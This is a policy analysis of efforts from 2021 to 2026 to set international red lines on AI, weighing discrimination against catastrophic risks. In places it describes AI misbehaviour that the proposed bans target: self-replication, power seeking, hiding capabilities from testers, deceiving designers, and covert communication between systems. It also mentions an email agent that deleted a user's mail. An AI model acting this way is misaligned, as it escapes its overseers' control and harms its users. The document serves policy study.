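After the guidelines were published, the rights group Access Now urged the Commission to set Europe's red lines itself. The digital rights network EDRi and 61 other organisations, including Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch, took up the demand in a letter, *Civil society call for the introduction of red lines* (2021), while the Commission was preparing the AI Act. Their red lines covered five uses of AI.

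| Use | What the groups wanted | Their concern about discrimination |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biometric mass surveillance | A ban on indiscriminate or arbitrarily targeted use in public places | None specific to this use |
| Border and migration control | A ban or moratorium until independent assessors find that the systems comply with human rights standards | A threat to migrants' right to non-discrimination |
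| Social scoring, and systems that determine access to benefits | Legal restrictions | Profiling of poor, migrant and working-class people |
| Predictive policing | A ban | Higher risk scores for racialised and poor communities |
| Risk assessment in criminal justice | Legal limits | Discriminatory outcomes in Europe and elsewhere |

The groups were therefore using "red lines" loosely, since for two of the five uses they wanted only restrictions. The Swedish benefits model, which was running at the time, falls under social rights and benefits. But the groups wanted to restrict only systems that "unduly infringe" on access to those rights, so an agency could argue that its system does not.

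By March 2021, 116 members of the European Parliament had backed the calls for limits on biometric surveillance, according to eucrim's *Plans to Regulate AI Technology Enabling Biometric Mass Surveillance under Fire*. The campaign had some success, since the AI Act bans social scoring and some predictive policing. Nothing on the groups' list concerns weapons or people losing control of an AI system.

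### The scientists' list of 2024

Three years later, people concerned with catastrophic risk were using the term. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met for two days in Beijing at one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Participants included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all Turing Award winners, and governance experts such as Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*.

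IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has five lines, which the scientists described as a non-exhaustive list:

- Autonomous replication or improvement: a system should be able to make copies of itself, or upgrade itself, only if people expressly agree and help. Building new systems that are as capable or more so also counts.
- Power seeking: no system should act to "unduly increase its power and influence".
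- Assisting weapon development: no system should substantially increase people's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
- Cyberattacks: no system should be able to carry out cyberattacks autonomously that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- Deception: no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross the other four lines.

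The red line on deception matters for testing the others. If a model can hide its abilities from testers, a good result on a replication or weapons test is weak evidence that it lacks those abilities.

The scientists wanted developers to prove that their systems would not cross the lines, and governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds. The rights groups had similarly asked for a moratorium on border technology until independent assessors had cleared it. But the two lists have no item in common, and the scientists did not mention discrimination or human rights.

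### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The journalist Maria Ressa announced the Global Call at the UN on 22 September 2025. Its organisers were the French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society (a non-profit that works on AI governance) and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. More than 200 people and 70 organisations supported it, according to the press release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (Global Call for AI Red Lines, 2025), and the totals later passed 300 and 90.

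The individual signatories come from both sides of the argument about AI harms. They include Bengio and Hinton, but also Mary Robinson, a former UN human rights chief, and Kate Crawford, a well-known critic of the AI industry. Senior staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed, but the companies' chief executives did not, as Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* points out. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed the 2023 statement on extinction, which proposed no specific rule.

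The organisations are less mixed. They include many AI safety groups, some groups that work on children's safety, digital rights or democracy, and the Chinese developer Z.ai. None of the organisations named on the 2021 letter is among them, so the best-known campaigners for red lines on discrimination are missing from the largest coalition using the term. This does not prove that rights groups rejected the Call, because the letter was about European law and the Call's organisers may never have approached most of its signatories.

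The opening paragraph of the Global Call for AI Red Lines warns of engineered pandemics, disinformation, manipulation of people including children, security threats, mass unemployment and "systematic human rights violations". The next warns that people may find it increasingly hard to keep "meaningful human control". The call does not name discrimination. Discrimination can be a human rights violation, but a single agency's use of a biased model might not count as "systematic".

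The organisers give examples of possible red lines, divided into uses and behaviours. Their examples of uses to prohibit are:

- giving AI authority over nuclear launches or critical command decisions
- weapons that kill without meaningful human control and clear accountability
- social scoring and mass surveillance
- systems that pass themselves off as human
- generating child sexual abuse material, and hidden or manipulative interactions with minors
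- manipulating large populations with systems more persuasive than human experts

The example behaviours include the uncontrolled release of cyberattack agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure, help with weapons of mass destruction, and replication or significant self-improvement without explicit human authorisation. The final example is the "termination principle", which bans developing systems that people cannot shut down immediately if they lose control. "Immediately" is a stricter test than the OECD's requirement that some mechanism be in place, as Summer Yue's failure to stop her email agent from her phone illustrates.

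Only the examples of social scoring and mass surveillance clearly overlap with the 2021 letter. The list omits predictive policing, border control and criminal sentencing. Discrimination was not added after the launch, but children's safety and mass persuasion probably were, because a summary in *Setting clear red lines for AI is not about stifling innovation*, an interview published by the civil society alliance CIVICUS, does not include them.

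The Call's organisers want scientists and diplomats to define the red lines together, and do not endorse any specific line themselves. They describe red lines as the "lowest common denominator" on which states can agree. Leaving the lines undefined made it easier to recruit a Nobel-winning economist, a human rights lawyer and an AI researcher, since none had to accept the others' priorities. But it also lets a government support the Call without giving up any system it uses. Negotiators still have to decide what to prohibit, which is the hardest part.

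### Uses, behaviours and capabilities

The Global Call's organisers define behaviours as "what the AI systems can do", which combines behaviour with capability. A system may be able to copy itself without ever doing so. The difference between having a capability and using it affects who can enforce a ban and when.

| | Banned use | Banned behaviour | Banned capability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Example | A city scores residents on their general conduct | A system copies itself to another server without permission | A system could copy itself if it tried |
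| Evidence | The city's records, contracts and purposes | Logs of what the system did | Tests designed to bring out the system's full abilities |
| Likely enforcer | A court or data protection authority | The developer or operator, supervised by a regulator | A body that can test unreleased models |
| Timing | Usually after the violation | Before it where possible, and after it | Before release, and sometimes during development |

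An inspector may learn very little about a banned use by examining the model. A city could score its residents with the same general-purpose model that its schools use for lesson plans. The inspector has to find out what officials did with the model, and the developer may not know.

Penalties after the fact suit banned uses of AI, because the threat of a fine can deter a user such as a city. They work less well against an AI system copying itself, because fining the developer does not retrieve the copies. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), by Stuart Russell and eight others, therefore suggests adding design requirements and checks before deployment for banned behaviours. Developers might have to present a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe for a given use. They could also include software that monitors the system and shuts it down automatically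 when it detects a violation.

A capability ban is the most cautious of the three, because it does not depend on predicting whether a system will misbehave. It also sacrifices the most benefit, since it can rule out a useful model that has never misbehaved. Capability depends partly on a system's surroundings. A model that has the skills to copy its weights cannot do so without access to them, so a developer might satisfy the Beijing scientists' red line on replication by improving its security without changing the model.

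The Beijing list mixes limits on capabilities with limits on actions. Under it, a system should not "be able to" replicate, carry out cyberattacks or deceive, but the red line on power seeking covers only actions. A regulator would need pre-release tests for the capabilities and continuous monitoring for the actions.

Developers currently enforce most capability limits themselves. The Global Call's organisers cite OpenAI's framework, under which the company would halt development of a model with critical cyber capabilities until it had specified adequate safeguards. The organisers want national regulators to license advanced systems and an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency to verify compliance. Such a body would be much better suited to testing for self-replication than to investigating a city's social scoring scheme.

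### Can a ban cover discrimination?

Russell and his co-authors considered, without advocating, limits on nine kinds of AI behaviour: self-replication, breaking into computer systems, advising on weapons of mass destruction, physical attacks on people, impersonating a human, defamation, unauthorised surveillance, disclosing private information, and discriminatory actions. Theirs is the only list here that names both self-replication and discrimination.

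They proposed that a good red line should be clear, obviously unacceptable to cross, and the same everywhere. They noted that discrimination fits poorly because which groups the law protects varies by country and context. They found a similar problem with weapons advice, since whether it helps depends on what the user already knows. Vagueness alone is therefore a weak reason to leave discrimination off a list that includes weapons.

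The bigger difficulty is that bias is a matter of degree. The EU experts wrote in their 2018 draft that "data always carries some kind of bias", so a ban on any bias would ban every system that relies on data. Even a hiring model that treats women and men equally can look biased in a test. Suppose it gives every qualified applicant a 70% chance of being shortlisted, and a tester runs it on 200 qualified women and 200 qualified men. By chance alone, the two shortlisting rates will differ by at least five percentage points about 30% of the time.

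A larger test would reduce the effect of luck, but someone would still have to choose the largest acceptable gap and the measure of fairness, and the Swedish case showed that different measures can conflict. A threshold can settle these choices, but it is then a regulatory standard with a number people will want to adjust. It lacks the main attraction of a red line, which is that nobody has to argue about how far across it a system has gone.

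Some red lines on catastrophic risks have the same problem. Three of the Beijing scientists' five lines contain the words "unduly", "substantially" and "serious", which would also need defining. The case for a ban is still stronger for catastrophic risks, because a single violation could be disastrous, whereas people can correct a slightly biased model over time.

A ban is much better suited to discrimination when it covers a practice. A law against using risk scores to choose which benefit applicants to investigate would have applied to Försäkringskassan from 2013. An inspector would only have had to show that the agency used the scores, without measuring how often it wrongly flagged women. The law would also have prohibited a fair model, but the agency could still have selected cases at random, as it already did for some investigations.

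A narrower ban, such as one on using ethnicity as an input, is easier to evade. The 2021 letter pointed out that a postcode can serve as a proxy for race. Legislators who choose a narrow ban therefore still need to test outcomes.

Global Partners Digital (2026) argues that red lines separate harms that better design or oversight can reduce from harms "inherent to a system's purpose". By this test, a biased CV-screening tool needs fixing, while a system built to score citizens' moral character needs banning. The test works well for judging how a system is used but badly for self-replication, which is dangerous because it may not be part of the system's purpose.

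### The Athens Roundtable and the 2026 workshops

The organisers tried to make the lines more specific at a series of workshops. The best documented was a closed session in London on 4 December 2025, at a conference called the Athens Roundtable. There, 76 experts from 16 countries discussed seven areas, according to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*. The proposals had notable support but not full consensus.

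| Area | Some of the proposed lines | Obstacles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manipulation and children's safety | No encouragement of self-harm; no release of systems with "superhuman persuasion" | Proving that AI caused a psychological harm |
| Loss of control | No autonomous updating of a model's own weights; no direct access to the hardware it runs on | Any threshold would be arbitrary because self-improvement is gradual |
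| Cyberattacks | No models capable of hidden communication with other systems | Discussed mainly under loss of control |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | No instructions that help malicious actors | Rivalry between the United States and China |
| Critical infrastructure | AI may recommend actions but not carry them out without a human | The economic cost of slow adoption |
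| Military AI | No attacks on people without meaningful human control; no autonomous nuclear launch | Telling real human control from rubber-stamping |
| Human rights and justice | No AI-decided criminal sanctions; no political surveillance; a right to contest decisions | Trade secrecy and weak enforcement |

Participants disagreed about several of these. Some wanted strict bans to protect children from manipulative AI, while others warned that broad restrictions could violate children's freedom of expression or leave them unprepared for a world full of AI. Participants also criticized companies for demanding "quantifiable evidence" before any action, because psychological harm can be slow to appear. The same objection would apply equally to demands for proof of loss of control.

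On weapons of mass destruction, several participants preferred to extend existing treaties through court rulings, since a new treaty might be weaker. On military AI, some favoured the UN's existing talks, while others doubted the talks could succeed with so many non-democratic states involved. Participants also noted that developers were using AI systems to train and improve other AI systems, so the red line on self-improvement may already be out of date.

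The rights proposals do not mention discrimination. The closest they come is the right to contest decisions, which the experts applied to welfare eligibility among other uses. This right would have helped people whom the Swedish model wrongly flagged, if they knew about it. But it is a procedural safeguard, much like one in the Council of Europe convention. Calling it a red line stretches the term, because an agency could keep a biased model as long as people could appeal.

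In February 2026, AI Safety Connect hosted a workshop on unacceptable risks alongside the New Delhi summit. Later that month, The Future Society took part in another workshop, focused on how to make red lines enforceable, at the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI.

The Global Call's organisers say the same six areas "surfaced independently" at every workshop: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. "Independently" is too strong, because the same campaign convened the workshops and had already published a list of examples. Human rights and justice, a full topic in London, is not among the six. Citing independent expert assessments, the Inter-Parliamentary Union, which represents national parliaments, gives an even shorter list of extreme risks: cyberattacks, biological and chemical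 weapons, mass manipulation and loss of control. Lists from bodies closer to governments seem to be dropping the rights harms that the term "red lines" first referred to in Europe.

### The end of 2026

The signatories of the Global Call wanted an international agreement by the end of 2026, with red lines that were "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". The organisers' own plan envisaged only that, by then, the UN General Assembly might invite negotiations on a treaty or a group of willing states might launch them.

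The experts in London were more cautious still. They broadly agreed that governments should not wait for an ambitious treaty, and favoured gradual steps through procurement rules, existing laws and technical standards. The organisers had also hoped that states would endorse initial red lines in New Delhi, but the final declaration there named no risks.

Governments had not reached an agreement by 24 November 2026. That day, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council that countries needed to agree on common baselines for frontier AI and work towards a multilateral framework, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). His new timetable, stated in the headline of Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026), runs well past the Call's deadline.

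Agreement on autonomous weapons, which were on the EU experts' list in 2018 and are among the Global Call's examples, is not much further along. Guterres had wanted negotiations on a treaty finished by 2026, but in November he was still asking states to start them. Russia was holding up the UN effort, according to Euronews' *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots' as deadline looms* (2026). The closest major powers have come to an agreed line is a 2024 understanding, only between the United States and China, that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons.

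But political support for limits has grown. In September 2026 the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for international red lines and warned of existential risk (Stanciuc 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). Later that month, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). A ban on dangerous capabilities would be unenforceable without mandatory testing, although testing is not itself a ban.

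The last major meeting on the London experts' calendar is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. The United States is hosting, and its delegation in New Delhi "totally" rejected global governance of AI, so an agreement in Miami before the deadline is very unlikely.

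## What organisations asked of the UN Global Dialogue, and what was kept

The General Assembly's new Global Dialogue on AI Governance gave organisations a formal way to ask governments for red lines. Delegations from 163 countries attended its first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Organisations could send written submissions beforehand. The two co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published a summary in September. Several organisations wanted bans on AI uses that violate human rights, and at least one made a single case for acting on both discrimination and loss of control. The co-chairs' four areas of convergence include human rights and child protection but do not mention red lines, discrimination or loss of control.

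### Four answers to one questionnaire

In its questionnaire, the UN asked what would make the first Dialogue a success and let respondents choose up to four of the seven themes in the Assembly's resolution. Answers could be no longer than 300 words, so respondents had to prioritise. The UN received more than a thousand written contributions. Four of them can illustrate the range of positions but not how common each was, and none of the four comes from a government or an AI company.

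The Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026), a network of 25 organisations that includes Access Now and Global Partners Digital, wanted the Dialogue to recommend red lines prohibiting AI practices that do not comply with international human rights law. The coalition based this request partly on resolution 78/265, in which the Assembly had already called for an end to the use of such systems. It also wanted standards for implementing the moratoria on high-risk AI that the UN's human rights office had recommended.

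The coalition saw a "narrow focus" on AI safety at past AI summits and urged the Dialogue to move beyond it. It wanted less attention to "hypothetical future risks" and more to harms people already experience, such as exploitation of data labellers and gender-based violence aided by technology.

This complaint fits Bletchley and Seoul much better than the later summits. The New Delhi declaration, the most recent when the coalition wrote in May, mentions neither safety nor human rights, so governments' reduced attention to safety had not led them to say more about rights. The coalition wanted the Dialogue to cover the "full spectrum" of harms rather than ignore safety, and it listed national AI safety institutes among the bodies whose work could inform the red lines.

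Its legal test would still be easier to apply to present harms. A court can ask whether a benefits model that wrongly flags more women than men violates women's right to equal treatment. It is much harder to show that a model violates anyone's rights because it might one day evade its developers.

The Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB), a research organisation, came closest to giving fairness harms and catastrophic risk equal standing. Two of the four themes it chose for its *Submission to the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) are safe AI and human rights. On safe AI, it warned of large-scale harm from accidents, malicious use or "loss of control in high-stakes contexts". It also warned, under human rights, that AI can "entrench discrimination" in areas such as work, finance and healthcare. IHRB said it chose all four themes for the same reason, that they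 address the conditions under which AI poses "systemic, cross-border, and potentially irreversible risks".

"Irreversible" describes loss of control better than it describes most discrimination, because an agency can retrain a biased model or stop using it. But a parent who loses months of income to a wrong decision can't get those months back. "Loss of control" is also ambiguous, since it could mean a frontier model that nobody can shut down or a hospital AI system that staff cannot override.

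The institute's remedies connect the harms better than its description of the harms does. It wanted companies with high-risk systems to have binding duties to disclose risks before deployment, undergo independent audits and carry out structured red-teaming. The same audit could include separate tests for biased shortlisting and self-replication. The institute also wanted the Dialogue to consider what leverage governments have when a major AI company declines to take part. This was a practical question, since about two weeks later Google, Anthropic and Meta were missing from the list of companies that had pledged to answer the G7's new questionnaire.

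Joanna Bryson, who studies AI ethics in Berlin, wanted "no nonsense about how AI itself is an existential threat". In her *Full response to the April 2026 UN Consultation*, she left "safe, secure and trustworthy AI" out of her four themes, but she included human oversight, and her first priority was "human accountability for and control of AI".

These positions are consistent. Bryson thinks of AI as something people design and usually sell, so she thinks its makers and operators should be legally liable for what it does. She wrote that AI must "express the intentions of its operators" so that others can hold them to account. An alignment researcher could accept that standard, and the agent that deleted Summer Yue's email did not meet it. People can therefore disagree about whether AI threatens humanity and still want some of the same rules.

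They would probably disagree about timing. Liability works best when someone can pay for the damage afterwards, which suits a discriminatory hiring tool, but anyone who thinks one failure could be catastrophic will also want tests before release. Bryson also opposed governance that is identical everywhere or overly centralised, because companies could capture it more easily. This conflicts with the institute's call for a shared baseline, although both care a great deal about human rights and accountability.

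The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, proposed that the Dialogue agree on a shared problem, the "ungoverned transfer of autonomy from humans to systems" that are opaque, unaccountable and hard to reverse. In its view, this would link all seven themes through one question about how much autonomy a system has.

The think tank's idea covers loss of control well, but autonomy is a poor guide to discrimination. Försäkringskassan's benefits model had very little autonomy, since people made the final decisions, yet it wrongly flagged women more often than men. A regulator who started with the most autonomous systems would reach an email agent long before a benefits model. The think tank could reply that officials transfer some of their judgement to any model they trust too much. The idea would then cover the benefits model, but a regulator would have to measure how staff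 behave as well as what the system can do.

Organisations could still try to influence the agenda after the submissions. Three days before the Dialogue, Global Partners Digital urged states to treat enforceable red lines as the "minimum common denominator for accountability". It wanted the co-chairs to include red lines in the official outcomes, and the UN scientific panel to prioritise evidence that would help define them. The organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines use nearly the same phrase to describe their own examples, which are rather different.

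### Guterres's red line on discrimination

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, opened the Dialogue with four priorities. IISD, a research institute that reports on UN meetings, lists them as safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026) gives the second as "human rights".

Both labels are reasonable, because Guterres used the terms almost interchangeably. In the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, an automatic transcript, the words "Red lines" come directly before "Human rights are not negotiable". He then told governments that AI must never strip away dignity or "entrench discrimination". He wanted machines to inform decisions in justice, healthcare, policing and other high-stakes areas, and humans to make those decisions and answer for them.

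Guterres made discrimination itself a red line, which most campaigners' lists do not do. But he didn't say how large a gap between groups would cross it, or who would check. A benefits agency could also point to its investigators, as Försäkringskassan did, and claim to respect his rule on human decisions.

He dealt with frontier AI under safety, where he called for "common baselines for frontier systems" and common methods for evaluating their risks, but did not use the phrase "loss of control" or mention weapons of mass destruction. He had come close to the subject of loss of control earlier in the speech, when he warned that AI systems were acting with "less and less human oversight" and that institutions built to govern machines that follow commands were not ready for "machines that decide".

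Most of what he said about safety concerned children. He proposed an AI Child Safety Pledge with three rules for any system that a child can reach:

- no deployment without child-specific safety testing and independent oversight
- no sexual images of children, and a duty on every company to detect, report and remove them
- no leaving a child in crisis alone, so that a system stops and connects a distressed child to human support

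These rules are much more specific than Guterres's remarks on discrimination or frontier models. For example, a tester could pose as a distressed 12-year-old and see whether a chatbot stops and offers human help. The first rule would also require companies to provide proof before release, as people worried about loss of control want for frontier models. A company could adapt the same procedure to test for discrimination, but Guterres limited it to children.

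His proposals on capacity had the clearest follow-up. More than 20 states had already nominated centres for a network to help countries build AI skills, and he planned to send the General Assembly recommendations for a Global Fund for AI. Under transparency, he wanted companies to disclose the carbon, water and land their systems use, and to run every data centre on renewable energy by 2030. These disclosures would not have required a benefits agency to release data on its model or a laboratory to publish its safety test results.

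Guterres used his strongest language on autonomous weapons, which he wanted international law to ban outright. He acknowledged that the Dialogue covers only civilian AI, so the meeting had no mandate to discuss this ban.

### Little common ground on rights or security

Governments' statements contained little on red lines that the co-chairs could use. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by three legal scholars, compares several of these statements. The EU, Australia and Uruguay explicitly wanted AI "grounded in international human rights law". The statement from the Group of 77 and China, which represents more than 130 developing countries, does not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. Nor do those from Japan, Türkiye and a group of states that promotes cooperation on AI capacity-building.

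The scholars conclude that a human rights-based approach "divides jurisdictions". The omissions are weaker evidence of that than they may seem, because a government with a few minutes to speak leaves out many things it supports. Japan and Türkiye both sponsored resolution 78/265, which makes respect for human rights part of its definition of safe AI, and Japan has signed the Council of Europe's convention. But the omissions do suggest what these governments wanted to use their speaking time for.

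Catastrophic risk had no stronger basis in what organisations asked for. EJIL: Talk! found calls for some coordination of rules, but very little on which forum should keep AI development from becoming a risk to peace or security. The recurring theme was access to AI and the ability to govern it. The scholars thought this theme suited the UN's development work and could produce actual commitments.

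The programme may also have affected where people discussed human control. The organisers grouped the Assembly's seven themes into four clusters, putting safe, secure and trustworthy AI with the interoperability of national rules, and human oversight with human rights. A delegate could raise runaway AI agents in either session. But in a session on human rights, "oversight" is likely to mean a person reviewing a decision about someone else, and civil society groups mostly used the word that way afterwards.

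### Biometric surveillance and weapons on one list

On 31 July, five civil society coalitions published a joint account of the meeting, Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). The coalitions were the Global Digital Rights Coalition, the Global South Alliance, MAP-AI, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the non-governmental members of the Gender in Digital Coalition. They told the co-chairs, who had not yet published their summary, what it should contain.

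Their most important request was for clear prohibitions or moratoria, with examples on which they saw "clear or emerging consensus":

- biometric mass surveillance
- social scoring that leads to people being treated worse
- manipulative or deceptive design
- AI that enables lethal force
- systems that "target decisions without meaningful human control"
- systems that meaningfully increase chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats

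The last item, weapons of mass destruction, was new for rights groups. European rights groups' red lines of 2021 did not cover weapons. In May, the Global Digital Rights Coalition had proposed a legal test for red lines without listing particular uses, and had been wary of hypothetical risks. By the end of July, it belonged to a group that listed weapons of mass destruction alongside social scoring.

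The list came partly from ideas raised at a session on red lines that two of the coalitions ran with the UN human rights office. Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* reports that participants wanted prohibitions or moratoria on uses of AI that are fundamentally incompatible with human rights and dignity. They also thought people affected by AI should help decide where to draw the lines.

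The coalitions' list does not include loss of control in general. The closest item covers decisions made without meaningful human control, but its wording is unclear and may refer to choosing targets for an attack or to any decision aimed at a person. On either reading, nobody with real authority takes part in the decision, and an operator can solve the problem by adding someone who has it. But if a model copies itself to another company's servers, adding a person to the original process won't retrieve the copy.

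The coalitions also warned that the risk of harm "significantly escalates" as AI systems become more agentic. They called for an accountable person in each decision-making process and a way for people to get a remedy, though having an accountable person in charge did not prevent the loss of Yue's email.

The list's basis in international human rights law partly explains the gap. The coalitions wanted to use that law to determine which uses of AI are unacceptable, based on whether a use has a legal basis and is necessary and proportionate. This test works when someone has chosen to use AI in a certain way, and it is easy to apply to chemical and biological weapons, which treaties already prohibit. It usually can't be applied to loss of control, because nobody has chosen that as a use.

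The coalitions could have avoided this problem by prohibiting an earlier choice, such as releasing a system that its developer cannot shut down. The Global Call includes such a ban among its examples. The coalitions described their own list as illustrative, so they did not rule out a ban like this, and they may have seen no consensus on it yet.

Another difficulty with the item on lethal force is that the Dialogue could discuss police drones but not military ones. The item's wording is also very broad, since mapping software "enables" lethal force if police use it to find an armed suspect.

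### Discrimination as a safety failure

The red lines do not include discrimination either, but the coalitions' proposal on it was more practical than any in the four submissions. They wanted "mandatory demographic performance thresholds" in clinical, judicial and social protection settings, meaning that a system would have to work well enough for each demographic group before anyone could use it.

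If a mandatory threshold required that no group's result be more than 25% worse than another's, the Swedish benefits model could pass or fail depending on the measure. It would fail badly if the regulator counted wrong flags, because it picked blameless people of foreign background 2.4 times as often as blameless people of Swedish background. If the regulator instead compared how often the flags were right, the model would pass, because that measure differed by a factor of only 1.20 and favoured people of foreign background. The coalitions left the choice of measure open, apart from wanting standard benchmarks based on human rights law.

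They also wanted governments to treat gender as a "structural dimension of safety". Non-consensual intimate deepfakes, for example, would count as "safety failures in their own right". This was a different strategy for the Global Digital Rights Coalition, which in May had wanted the Dialogue to look beyond AI safety. It was now part of a group that wanted to widen the meaning of safety to include harms to women.

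The new strategy of treating fairness harms as safety failures is attractive because governments have given safety institutes staff and access to unreleased models, which could then be used to study those harms. But an institute need not work on everything that a broad definition of safety covers. The UK's institute had bias in its original remit and dropped it in 2025.

Some of the coalitions' concerns were about people who are largely missing from the data that developers use to train AI systems because they are offline. There are about 2.2 billion of them, disproportionately women. The coalitions argued that internet access alone would not fix this. The gaps could become harder to close as developers train new models on the outputs of older ones. The coalitions wanted governments to support collecting data about these people, with their consent, as urgently as they support connectivity.

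The coalitions also complained that women and Indigenous peoples were underrepresented at the meeting, that human rights came up unevenly across the four clusters, and that governments and other participants had few chances to respond to each other directly.

### The four areas of convergence

The co-chairs released their 18-page summary on 8 September, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a page from the UN's digital technology office, sets out their four areas of "emerging convergence":

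- AI has great promise for development, if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills still determine which countries can benefit from AI, so investment and cooperation are essential.
- People must consider human rights, and in particular the protection of children, throughout the life cycle of AI.
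- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to work together.

None of the four areas mentions frontier AI or human oversight. They also do not include the words "safe", "secure" and "trustworthy", although those words formed the title of one of the four clusters. Before the meeting, the Estonian co-chair, Rein Tammsaar, had called for "safety by design and meaningful human oversight", IT-Online reported.

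| Request | Guterres's speech | Four areas of convergence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibit uses that violate human rights | "Red lines", without a list of uses | Human rights in general |
| Act on discrimination | AI must never "entrench" it | Not named |
| Act on loss of control | Baselines for frontier systems; warning about oversight | Not named |
| Prohibit help with weapons of mass destruction | Not named | Not named |
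| Binding tests and audits for high-risk systems | Testing and oversight for systems that children can reach | Not named |
| Protect children | A pledge with three rules | Named |
| Build capacity in poorer countries | A network and a proposed fund | Named, with calls for investment |

A request missing from the last column may still have come up in the discussions. The four areas cover only what the co-chairs thought countries were converging on, so controversial requests were less likely to be included. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* lists much the same recurring themes across the whole summary: AI divides, capacity, human rights and children, and international cooperation.

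The co-chairs' summary is also not a negotiated text, so they could choose what to highlight. They had some reason to be cautious, since their successors will need support from the same governments. Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* interprets the choice of El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs as an attempt to shift influence away from the Western countries that usually dominate such forums. That would help explain why gaps between countries got their own area.

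The Center on International Cooperation found that child protection stood out among the summary's themes. It probably did well because it is a human rights issue on which governments have few public disagreements. Every country accepts that children need special protection, but countries differ over which other groups the law should protect from discrimination. A government can also support a rule against sexual images of children without changing how it runs its police or its benefits system.

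It is much harder to tell whether any submission made a difference. The organisations asked for a strong place for human rights, but so did the EU, Australia and Uruguay, and the Assembly had already made human rights one of the Dialogue's themes. Capacity-building was a priority of developing countries long before the consultation. The Global Digital Rights Coalition had wanted the UN to report regularly on which contributions it used, how it used them, and which it left out. With such reports, an organisation could at least see whether the co-chairs had rejected its proposal or never discussed it.

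### Proposals after Geneva

Rebecca Finlay and Paula Bogantes Zamora, who led the Dialogue's work on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, soon asked for more than the four areas contain. Finlay heads Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies and civil society groups, and Bogantes Zamora is Costa Rica's technology minister. *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026) argues that companies should release new AI systems only after independent tests against agreed thresholds. It also calls for the UN to develop one baseline for safety, based on human rights law and existing documents, including the OECD principles, the G7 code, the commitments companies made in Seoul and UNESCO's recommendation.

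Together, these texts cover both fairness harms and catastrophic risk, but not equally. Their strictest promise, to withhold a model whose risks are too severe, comes from the Seoul commitments, which do not mention bias. A baseline that combined the existing texts would therefore call for withholding a model only over severe risks, unless the UN added a similar rule for discrimination.

Finlay and Bogantes Zamora also wanted a formal channel between the UN scientific panel and the Dialogue, and a trust fund to help poorer governments and organisations attend. They thought the UN could act on these proposals immediately.

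Loss of control got more attention on 23 September, when the members of the UN Security Council met to discuss AI and international security. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio named catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control as the three major threats, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, named misuse and loss of control. Neither man listed discrimination, which is understandable given the subject. But it means that the UN was now discussing the two kinds of harm partly in separate meetings, and the Security Council has powers that the Dialogue lacks.

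The demands still overlapped on biological weapons. Amodei wanted narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop these weapons. The five coalitions had put the same danger on their list of red lines in July, although they started from human rights law and he started from the risks of frontier models.

The other overlap was incident reporting. Bengio, OpenAI's Sam Altman, IHRB, the coalitions and the two leaders of the safety theme all wanted shared systems for it. Bengio also called for a common definition of an AI incident, and that definition will determine how useful such a system is for fairness harms. A definition that covers only sudden failures and agents that disobey instructions would include Yue's deleted email but not the Swedish model, which worked as the agency intended.

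Governments could take up the definition at the second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The new co-chairs are the UN ambassadors of South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis. The Center on International Cooperation expects them to seek common understandings on priority areas, which is more than the first co-chairs had to do.

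## Does combining the harms win support or weaken commitments?

Supporters of combining fairness harms and catastrophic risk in one text expect it to attract more governments, because each one finds something in it that it wants. Critics expect the text to be weaker, because every addition gives someone a reason to object. The international AI documents of 2019 to 2026 give little support to the first prediction. They fit the second somewhat better, since the firmest commitments each concern one kind of harm. But the weakest declarations address neither kind of harm, so combining the two can't be what weakened them.

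### The documents side by side

The table lists government texts from the fewest parties to the most, followed by two texts for companies.

| Text | Fairness harms | Catastrophic risk | Follow-up | Who agreed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
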